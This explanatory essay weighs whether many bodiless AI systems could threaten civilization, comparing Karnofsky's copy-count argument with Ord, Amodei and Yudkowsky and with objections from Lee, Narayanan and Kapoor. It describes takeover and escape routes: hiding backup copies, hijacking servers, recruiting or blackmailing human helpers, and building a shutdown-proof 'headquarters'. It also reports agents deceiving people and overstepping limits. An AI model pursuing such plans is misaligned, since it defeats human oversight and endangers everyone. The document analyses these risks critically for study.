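# Could large numbers of AI systems without bodies threaten civilization?

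## What disembodied AI is and what would count as a threat to civilization

A disembodied AI is an AI system that has no body and acts only through computers and networks. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and share-trading programs. A walking robot is not disembodied, although a disembodied system could control one over a network. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether very large numbers of such systems could endanger civilization. They disagree both about what "endanger" means and about how much a person or a machine can do over a network.

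### A person in a room with an internet connection

A disembodied AI system can be compared to an experienced engineer locked in a room with a fast internet connection, while someone outside supplies her food and electricity. She can write and sell software, trade shares, phone people and persuade them of things (true or false), and break into badly protected computers. She can pay a courier to move a parcel or a machinist to cut a part, and neither needs to know what the part is for. A person who does physical work on an AI system's orders, knowingly or not, is called a human operator. The engineer can also fly a drone that its owner has connected to the network, which is an example of teleoperation, the control of a machine from a distance. She can also act through cyber-physical systems, which are machinery governed by computers, such as power grids and factory lines. For example, a command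 she types could close a valve at a distant site.

She can't carry the parcel herself. If the machinist botches the part and lies about it, she has only the photographs he sends to judge it by. She can't mend the cable when it breaks or stop anyone from pulling it out.

Now suppose there are a million of her. They can work on a million things at once, specialize, and check one another's results. They can also fail many times as long as one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and 500 attempts, that chance is over 99%. But by the same formula, if each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the police, 500 attempts will almost certainly alert them. So large numbers help most when failures do little damage and go unnoticed, and they can hurt when one failure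 warns everyone.

A million people in locked rooms still can't lift a box outside. They need a million times as much food and power as one person, which makes them harder to hide. They also get in each other's way. For example, the first trader to spot a mispriced share corrects the price by trading on it, so the rest can't profit from the same error. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses a similar analogy in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, except that his skilled humans live on another planet and have only the internet.

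### Copies and agents

The picture misleads in one important respect, because a trained AI model can be copied, while an engineer takes decades to train and cannot be. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with some code for using them. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it, and enough hardware can run many copies at once. A copy here means one running instance of a model. Copies of the same model start with identical skills and share blind spots, so their failures are less independent than the formula above assumes. Each copy has access only to its own instructions, its own working record and whatever others send it.

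Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Compute, the processing capacity a model uses, is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Running the trained model takes about 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 × D, so the compute used to train the model once would let it process about three times as much text as it trained on.

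If a model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, to use a round figure, the same compute could then run it for 60 trillion. A copy running nonstop at 50 tokens a second processes about 1.6 billion a year, so 60 trillion tokens would occupy nearly 40,000 copies for a year. This is a toy calculation, and other assumptions about the model and its speed give very different counts. Under any of them, though, the developer pays for training only once and every copy benefits. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run.

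Running AI systems can still be expensive, even though it costs little compared with training them. The median researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Researchers there commonly run several copies at once. By mid-October, over two thirds of them had at least four agents running simultaneously, and over a tenth had at least sixteen, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

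The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much work they do, because a copy might do a task in a tenth of the time a person needs or fail at it altogether. The term "AI population" therefore means all the copies running at one time, measured by the number of people needed to do the same work.

A language model on its own only turns text or images into more text. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out multi-step tasks. An ordinary program called a scaffold connects the model to the tools. Suppose the task is to rent a server. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model produces a request, such as opening a hosting company's web page. The scaffold opens the page, adds its contents to a running record, and sends the record to the model, which produces the next request, such as filling in the order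 form. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the budget runs out. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, lists tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software.

That loop doesn't require a body. Every step passes through the scaffold, so whoever controls the scaffold can watch, restrict or stop the agent, at least until the agent gets a second scaffold running on a computer someone else controls.

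### Three levels of harm

People who warn that AI threatens civilization often have different outcomes in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The article also lists well-known estimates of the probability of doom, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has offered 10% to 20%, calls such numbers wild guesses, and it isn't clear that they all refer to the same outcome.

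Threats to civilization can be separated into three levels. Serious harm means many deaths or very large losses, with people still in charge afterwards. Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against its will, with or without mass death. Extinction means the death of every human being. Each level doesn't necessarily include the ones before it, because a takeover might kill nobody, and an engineered disease might cause extinction without leaving any human or machine in control.

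Two warnings from November 2026 describe different levels of threat. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months there would be "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people" or the overthrow of a government. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the testing organization METR, expected that if AI systems went through a feedback loop of improving AI, the results could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". By the definitions above, Christiano's disaster would be serious harm, and so would the overthrow of one government unless the victors gained lasting control over everyone else. Cotra's warning is about takeover, a claim that needs much more evidence. Mother Jones adds that many premises of such forecasts remain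 hotly contested, and that even within the AI safety community most people think the extreme risks are years away rather than months.

A convincing argument that AI agents could cause serious harm may give almost no support to the claim that they could take over. Suppose a group of agents shuts down a region's electricity for three weeks in winter. Thousands of people might die, but after engineers restore the supply, the same governments are still in office.

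The strength of an objection also depends on the scenario. The objection that AI needs people to run power stations and make chips is strong against a scenario in which AI systems kill everyone and keep operating, unless they are what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI plus infrastructure that could keep running and growing if every human died. It is weaker against a takeover in which people keep working under threat. It doesn't apply to the three-week blackout, and it doesn't rule out harm from a system, or a person commanding one, that is indifferent to its own survival.

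### What AI could do, and whether it would

The argument is about what disembodied AI could do if it were directed at harm, whether by its own goals or by a person's. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they might to other essays. Whether anything like this would happen is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

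The two cases differ even if we set motive aside. A person who commands a million copies already has a body, a legal identity and perhaps an army, while a system that pursues its own goals has to acquire substitutes for all of these, probably while hiding what it is doing. Assuming that a million copies would cooperate also means assuming that they have a considerable ability.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

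*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual measure, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It uses estimates where it lacks reliable timings. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work unattended. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already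 knew it.

On this measure, the best agents can now finish some computer tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The working-week figure comes from The Information's account of that update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The exact values are uncertain. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, and its range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found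 that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings would shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. Results are also much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

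In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data on real internal work that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. But OpenAI's agents are improving on the company's own tasks. TechRadar reports that they completed 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 13% in March.

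The kind of tasks AI can do probably matters more to whether it threatens civilization than the length of those tasks. METR's chart of task lengths doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones: the original tasks had no other agents to work with or against, and they rarely had tight limits on resources or penalties for mistakes. A campaign against a society that fights back would involve all three. In the first half of 2026, METR found agents markedly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries than at software whose results are easy to check. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February before GPT-6 Astra came out, concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control,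 according to Axios. For cybersecurity, however, OpenAI rates its newer GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level of its risk scale, in the safety report quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Three positions

Karnofsky and those who agree with him hold that AI systems need only large numbers and an internet connection to threaten civilization. They argue that an AI population comparable to humanity in size and skill could earn money, recruit human operators and gain control of machines until it could overpower everyone else. Others hold that lacking a body is a real limit, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips, repairs and most physical work, all of which people can withhold. A third view is that the danger depends on which robots, weapons and decisions people entrust to AI, so the same model could be a minor hazard in one country and a grave one in another.

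## The case that numbers and an internet connection are enough

The older argument about AI takeover concerns a single system far more intelligent than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one that could design a better version of itself, hack into computers around the world, manipulate people and develop cheap weapons powerful enough to overcome any army. Karnofsky thinks such a system would be dangerous, but he argues in his 2022 essay on Cold Takes that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He means "defeat" literally, in the sense that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

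### Karnofsky's premises

The argument has six steps:

1. Someone builds an AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training the system costs so much more than running it that the developer can soon run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and do research that lets the same hardware run more copies, until there are billions.
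4. The copies coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.
5. Some of them get control of buildings and servers that people can't shut down.
6. From there they gather enough weapons, machines and human allies to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky gives reasons for each of these except the coordination, which he asks readers to suppose happens "for some weird reason". But a group can be willing to coordinate and still be unable to. A hundred million people who hate their government may still fail to overthrow it because they can't agree on a plan or because someone informs on them.

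Karnofsky assumes less skill than Bostrom does, but still a lot. He imagines AIs that can do anything a person could do remotely, which includes running a front company for a year and judging which accomplice is likely to go to the police. Those tasks need strategic judgment and stealth, which METR found to be agents' weak points. Karnofsky also suggests that each copy might match unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and quantitative traders, so "human-level" here means some way above the average human.

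AI systems could have most of the resources without people losing control. Karnofsky writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But a company whose AI workforce earns more than France still belongs to its shareholders, as long as courts and police enforce their ownership. In the philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines which empirical claims must hold before AI systems' gaining power means that humans lose it. Karnofsky's argument therefore needs the AIs' coordination and protected servers, as well as their numbers, to explain how people would lose control.

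### The calculation

Karnofsky bases his count on a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates how much compute a system able to transform the economy would need. He supposes that such a system arrives around 2036, and that it takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. If the developer then uses the same amount of compute to run copies, the calculation is:

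10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is about 317 million years, enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it. By his comparisons, they would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by over 100 to 1 and the staff of Google or Intel by over 1,000 to 1.

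AI copies could probably do more work than the same number of people. A copy can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If each copy worked at human speed, 317 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the compute that would be available in 2036 under that estimate. He describes the exercise as a way of setting bounds, not a literal prediction. If each copy took ten times as much compute to run, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. He adds that the report's central assumptions would give a higher count, though at a later date. Under those assumptions each copy takes ten times as much compute to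 run, so training must take more than ten times as much. The toy calculation for a language model gave only about 40,000 copies.

The developer also needs to be able to pay for running the copies. If it owns the hardware it used for training, it can run them on that. If it rented the hardware and spent its whole budget on training, it would have to raise about the same amount again, although investors would probably supply the money once the system could do people's jobs.

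Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point, so his argument could still hold with a much lower figure if the population then grew quickly. It would grow as long as an extra copy earned more than it cost to run, and efficiency research would keep lowering that cost. But each copy added to a market makes the others' work less valuable, and hardware gets more expensive as demand rises. Karnofsky thinks the resulting "virtual economy" could be at least as large as the human one. He doesn't estimate in his essay how long that would take, which matters because people could respond in the meantime.

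### The hostile planet

Karnofsky imagines skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. They are about as numerous as we are, and their population is growing fast. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a large population of AI systems without bodies.

The comparison gives good reason to think that a lack of bodies doesn't rule out a threat. The planet's inhabitants could do whatever the engineers in locked rooms could, and few governments would ignore them just because they couldn't physically attack anyone. The comparison supports the claim that such a population would be a serious threat, but it gives much less support to the claim that the population would win, since we can worry about an enemy and still expect to beat it.

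The comparison also gives the attackers an advantage that AI systems lack. People on another planet have their own power stations and computers, which nobody on Earth can take away. AI systems run on machines that people own, in buildings that people guard. The comparison therefore assumes a safety from shutdown that AI systems would first have to obtain. On the other hand, Earth could cut its connection to a hostile planet without losing much, while cutting off AI systems would be far more disruptive if they were also writing our software and keeping our accounts.

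AI systems also start with more trust than the aliens do. If everyone knew the planet was hostile, banks would refuse customers from it and people would distrust every email from it. An AI agent that updates a company's customer records already has the company's password. But the company can also read the agent's logs, test it on fake tasks and retrain it, which nobody can do to an engineer on another planet.

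Finally, *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Karnofsky's scenarios seem to require a central body that keeps an accurate, up-to-date picture of the world and turns it into coordinated plans. The post asks what it would take to maintain a picture as good as the US military's, and what warning signs people would see as AI systems approached that level. Karnofsky says in a footnote that AI systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. That would let them exchange messages, but they would still need a way to tell which ones to believe. A security team could read their email, or pose as one AI system and ask another about the plan.

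A plot also gets harder to keep secret as more copies learn of it, just as many attempts are more likely than one to alert the police. If 300 million copies know about a plot, and each has an independent chance of giving it away, the plot will probably leak once that chance exceeds about one in 430 million. The plot could be more likely to stay secret than this suggests, since copies of one model don't fail independently and most might not need to know. But if only a few copies know, the plot also gets less help from the rest.

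### How AI systems might get out of reach

In an appendix, Karnofsky discusses how AI systems could find a place where they are safe. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control and can use to run servers, do research, and build robots and military equipment. He describes two scenarios, which differ in how many AI systems people have chosen to run.

In the scenario where people use AI everywhere, companies run hundreds of millions of copies because it is profitable. AI systems help make high-level business decisions, and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Scattered incidents occur, but not enough to make the world give up AI. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when people avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government until they see a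 chance of winning. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. Many revolutions have failed because the authorities noticed in time, so we can't predict the outcome from the analogy.

A huge population already exists in this scenario, and yet it still needs a headquarters. Most of the copies run in a few concentrated places, so if their intentions became obvious, people could attack or switch off those places and destroy most of the population in a short time. Karnofsky suggests several ways around this:

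- AI systems could recruit people with money, promises or threats, and have them buy land and rent servers in their own names. On paper the headquarters would be human property.
- They could exploit security holes in a company's computers so that they appeared to be doing its work while using its servers for their own purposes.
- If they already operated enough military equipment, they could defend some territory, or strike a deal with a government that would protect them.

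Once the AI systems had established a headquarters, they could expand it by earning money and buying more property. It could also become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

In the other scenario, people are cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the world's compute, so there is not yet a population of copies to protect. Karnofsky describes the unused hardware with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. Its helpers would then rent more servers, and the operation might look to outsiders like a small trading firm. This system would need a safe place even sooner, because anyone who found its first few copies could stop it by deleting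 them. Karnofsky thinks this world is in many ways more dangerous, because an escaped system would have little competition for server space.

In both scenarios, AI systems have to do their most delicate work when they are weakest. They need allies and money to get a headquarters, and any ally might go to the police. Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of people unplugging the servers is a real difficulty for AI systems, but it doesn't reassure him much.

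He also says that a relatively small space, perhaps underground, could house a huge population of AIs. But by his own figures, running 300 million copies for a year takes as much compute as training the model did, so a site could run them all only if it had enough hardware to repeat the training run within a year. A site with a thousandth of that hardware could run about 300,000 copies. By his comparison, that is still more than Google's whole staff, but his argument depends on a number of copies comparable to the human population.

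### Versions that rely on greater intelligence

Other writers also argue that AI wouldn't need bodies to threaten civilization, but they assume more capable AI. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a major misconception that an AI system would need robots to seize control. He thinks the words, pictures and sounds it can produce are enough. He gives the examples of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who conquered by using words to convince millions of others to fight, rather than by their own physical strength.

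These examples show that power over millions doesn't require physical strength. They are weaker evidence about a system with no body, since all three men could meet their lieutenants in person and their followers knew who was leading them.

Ord then describes how a takeover might go. An AI system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of backup copies on badly protected computers. It takes over millions more machines, steals money from the bank accounts on them, and uses blackmail, propaganda or payment to get people to work for it. By then it is as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. Ord points out that human hackers and criminals have already done each of these things, so this part doesn't need superhuman ability.

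But criminal underworlds don't rule the world, so Ord's system has to become much more powerful to take over. He lists several ways it might do so: running millions or billions of cooperating copies, making itself far more intelligent than humans, inventing new weapons or economic technologies, manipulating the leaders of major powers, or having its human followers use weapons of mass destruction. The first is close to Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky tries to make his case without the second, but Ord relies on it when he concludes that we should assume a takeover is possible for entities "whose intelligence vastly exceeds our own".

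Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines large numbers with superior ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser would think if 50 million such people appeared somewhere in about 2027. A million copies working at 50 times human speed would do as much as 50 million people, so speed could make up for having far fewer copies than Karnofsky describes. Even so, 50 million is only 1% of a working-age population of 5 billion, so Amodei's country couldn't outnumber everyone else and would have to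 win by being smarter and faster.

Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, although he rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably try, and thinks our odds are good if we act decisively. He considers the lack of a body the best counterargument. He answers that the geniuses could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that physical presence is necessary, since people already do many things for others they have never met. That is true, but most of them work within companies and legal systems that make sure they get paid and give them someone to complain to if they don't.

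Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely most heavily on AI's superior intelligence, but their case about bodies begins much like Karnofsky's. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could. It could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, as crime bosses have done to run their empires from prison. The page cites users who demanded the return of a flattering ChatGPT model after OpenAI turned it off, and hundreds of people who gathered for a Halloween parade that a language model had invented. These cases show that software can affect what people do, but not that people would follow its orders when doing so would harm them.

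The page goes further about superintelligence, suggesting that it might need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online guide to the chapter "We'd Lose", is also about how hard it would be to contain or keep up with superintelligent AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's main claim is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. So the book could be right even if Karnofsky were wrong about human-level AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book argues at length for its premise that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. But a review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

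Karnofsky's version is easier to check because it assumes AIs with roughly human abilities. We can look at what skilled people have done over the internet and ask what would change if there were far more of them. A vastly more intelligent opponent might find a plan that nobody has thought of, and it's hard to see what evidence could rule that out. But Karnofsky's version may still depend on superhuman ability. No human organization has ever coordinated hundreds of millions of skilled members in secret, so a population of AIs that did so would be superhuman as a group, even if each AI was ordinary.

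It also isn't clear how long AI would remain at the human level. If AI systems quickly made themselves far more intelligent, Karnofsky's scenario would soon become Yudkowsky and Soares's. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such self-improvement is less likely than it seems. An AI system able to improve itself would have the same reason as humans to fear a more capable successor, which might not share its goals. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that doesn't recognize the risk or that finds a way to make its successor safe. A long period at the human level would also change the argument for takeover. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that if AI systems about as good as humans exist for several years first, superhuman ones will arrive in a crucially different world. For example, people might already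 have used the earlier systems to repair insecure software.

### Rival owners and the balance of power

Karnofsky's calculation starts with one developer that controls all 300 million copies, and his scenario gives them a single purpose. But several companies and governments own advanced AI systems, and many of them are rivals. If an American company's AI systems began building an army, China would have strong reason to stop them, and it would have its own AI systems to help. On this view, a large AI population would not all fight on the same side, just as a large human population would not. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, observes that most discussion of AI, at least until recently, has assumed that one system will end up in control of everything, although a long period with many systems of roughly equal power is also possible.

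Karnofsky calls this objection "balance of power" and accepts that it is a reasonable response to many horror stories about AI. But he replies that a balance of power doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against us. If the American and Chinese systems were secretly on the same side, dividing them between two countries would only put the same enemy in more places. His reply is correct if rivals' AI systems would be on the same side, but he assumes that they would, and the people who raise the objection doubt it.

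Amodei argues that AI companies broadly share their training techniques, so if these fail to make one company's systems safe, they may fail at other companies in the same way. Many AI systems may also derive from a very small number of underlying models. He adds that a small fraction of hostile systems might be enough, without a grand alliance, if they could use technologies that favor attackers. A commenter in the discussion of *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* argues that rival factions may never form, because all the AI systems could be copies of one model or of models trained in similar ways. If factions did form, the commenter expects each to use human followers until one side won or they settled their conflict, and then to get rid of those followers.

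But similar systems don't necessarily cooperate. Suppose two companies are suing each other and both use copies of the same model to prepare their cases. If training has made each copy loyal to its own client, the copies work against each other even though their character is identical. They would cooperate only if their shared goal was about the world as a whole, such as putting AI systems in charge of it.

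The researcher Eric Drexler argues that people can deliberately make it harder for AI systems to cooperate. In AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he writes that collusion tends to get harder as the participants' knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and adversarial, and that adding participants can make it harder still. If he is right, large numbers could weaken a conspiracy as well as strengthen it. His argument is strongest when people use different models and have some audit others, and is weaker if everyone rents copies of the same one. The methods that might let AI systems trust each other could also help their owners detect collusion. If one system can inspect another closely enough to confirm that it will keep a secret agreement, a company with the same tools can probably discover the agreement.

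Even a lasting balance among AI systems might not protect people. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses the hope that a variety of AI systems could restrain one another as the branches of the US government do, and Yudkowsky's fear that they would cooperate well enough to act as one. The systems might then respect checks and balances among themselves, yet treat humans as an unchecked government would. The European powers balanced one another for long periods, but this did little to protect the people they colonized.

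Rivalry between states could also make a headquarters easier for AI systems to obtain. A government that feared sabotage or theft by another country might put its most advanced AI systems in a guarded site with its own power supply, and keep the details secret. These protections would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that something had gone wrong or to shut the systems down. The government itself could still do so, unless the AI systems had deceived it or won over the people in charge of the site.

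## The case that lacking a body is a real limit

The simplest objection to Karnofsky's argument is that software has no hands. People who raise it may mean any of four claims:

- AI can't act physically at all.
- AI can act physically, through people and machines, but too slowly and unreliably to overpower anyone.
- AI can't learn what it would need to know without physical experiments.
- AI can't outlive the people who maintain it.

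The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has defended some version of each claim. He has held this general view since at least 2014, when he argued at Vox that machines would not take over. According to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), one of his five reasons was that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power.

### Physical work

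Lee accepts that superior intelligence would help anyone trying to take over the world. But he points out in Understanding AI that they would also need manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI system would control none of these at the start. He lists jobs that few if any robots are agile enough to do, such as fixing overhead power lines and underground fiber-optic cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failed servers. AI systems rely on people to do most of these jobs.

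The list shows that AI has no hands of its own, but not that it can't get physical work done. One of Lee's readers describes an Amazon warehouse where workers pick and pack items as a computer directs. If a hostile AI system took over that computer, the workers could send goods wherever it chose without noticing anything odd. The reader adds that the system could then phone gullible customers and talk them into assembling toy drones. Another participant likes the example but has trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and consumer drones to taking over the world. That's a fair response, but it's an argument that AI's physical actions wouldn't be enough, not that AI can't act physically.

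In the same discussion, one reader offers the European conquest of North America as a case of greater intelligence winning. The reply is that Europeans weren't smarter. Apart from the diseases they carried, their big advantage was the muskets and cannons they brought. Had they arrived without any modern tools, they would have needed decades to make these weapons. An AI system would also arrive without weapons, but the world is already full of them, and computers control some of the most dangerous.

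People may also give AI systems bodies by building robots. RAND, an American research organization that works on national security, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI, although it expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match people at manual jobs within decades. Both could be right, because a robot can injure people without being dexterous enough to splice a cable.

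### Building an army without getting caught

Lee's more serious objection is about what an AI system could do with a lot of money. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might develop enough military equipment to overpower civilization. So Lee imagines one that has a trillion dollars and can do the work of a million people, and asks how it would build an army of killer robots.

To build a robot army, AI systems would probably start with a factory. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. It also needs many skilled workers. Some of them would figure out what they were making and tell the government, which would probably shut the factory down before the army got big enough to be dangerous.

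The system could try a remote Pacific island instead. But if nobody lives there, it would have to build a port and an airport first, which might take years. Workers would be even harder to recruit, and the US government would probably notice deliveries to an island that used to be empty. The system could also pay people to set up small secret workshops all over the world. Lee thinks these could produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. He concludes that other people would notice and stop any non-governmental group that attempted this, however intelligent it was.

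More copies don't help much with any of these obstacles. A hundred million copies could write a better permit application, for example, but the local council still wouldn't consider it until its scheduled meeting.

Secrecy is less hopeless than Lee suggests. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But the US government ran it in wartime, with the power to seize land and censor newspapers, and Soviet spies still found out about it. An AI system would have a much easier time inside a government or an established weapons company, which already has the permits, the workers and an innocent explanation for making weapons.

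Lee's argument is strongest against an AI system that starts with nothing, as in Karnofsky's scenario where a few copies escape into a cautious world. It is much weaker where AI systems already help run companies and armies. Lee's own recommendation that people keep control of the physical world would hardly be necessary if AI couldn't do anything dangerous with it.

Lee also doubts that an AI system could recruit many helpers. In another discussion on Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust and feel connected to the person talking to them. He thinks face-to-face conversation works better than a phone call, and a phone call better than text. An AI system starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. But the ChatGPT users who wanted their flattering model back had grown attached to it without any face-to-face contact.

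### Intelligence and power

Lee's trillion-dollar system is highly intelligent but lacks power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize this distinction in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as people who lived thousands of years ago, yet we can alter the planet's climate because we have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the view that intelligence is a scale and that anything above us on it will control us.

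Narayanan and Kapoor think a takeover would require AI to become very capable and then acquire power. Many safety researchers try to make sure that a powerful AI system would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful, using methods that engineers already apply to other technology. For example, a company can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cutoffs.

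Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to try AI on unimportant work before they trust it with anything important. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system with so little common sense would make obvious mistakes long before anyone put it in charge of much. In a 2025 debate on Bankless' *LIMITLESS*, Narayanan defended the view of AI as a normal technology against Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the case for expecting runaway superintelligence.

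The distinction is a good answer to the claim that superior intelligence leads automatically to control. But an AI system can acquire power without permission, for example by breaking into a company's computers and gaining access to whatever they control. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend therefore have to hold against a system that may be a skilled hacker. METR's findings about agents that overstep their limits also make it harder to assume that agents will have only the power people give them.

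Trying AI on unimportant work first also has a weakness. It would catch the foolish paperclip maker, but not the AI systems Karnofsky describes, which behave well until they have a chance to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve. They may be right, but then the safety of the process depends on whether developers have solved it.

It's also doubtful that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about bodies. A chief executive can have a lot of power without ever leaving her office, while physical strength gives a man locked in a cell very little. Their argument gives a reason to think that AI would be weak without access to money, machines and authority. That reason no longer applies if people provide the access, even though the AI still has no body.

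### Learning by trial

Lee's other main point is that people gain knowledge by trying things as well as by thinking. In his example, a million AI copies thinking at 100 times human speed could design a new rocket much faster than a human team. But somebody still has to build and test it, and AI can do little to speed that up.

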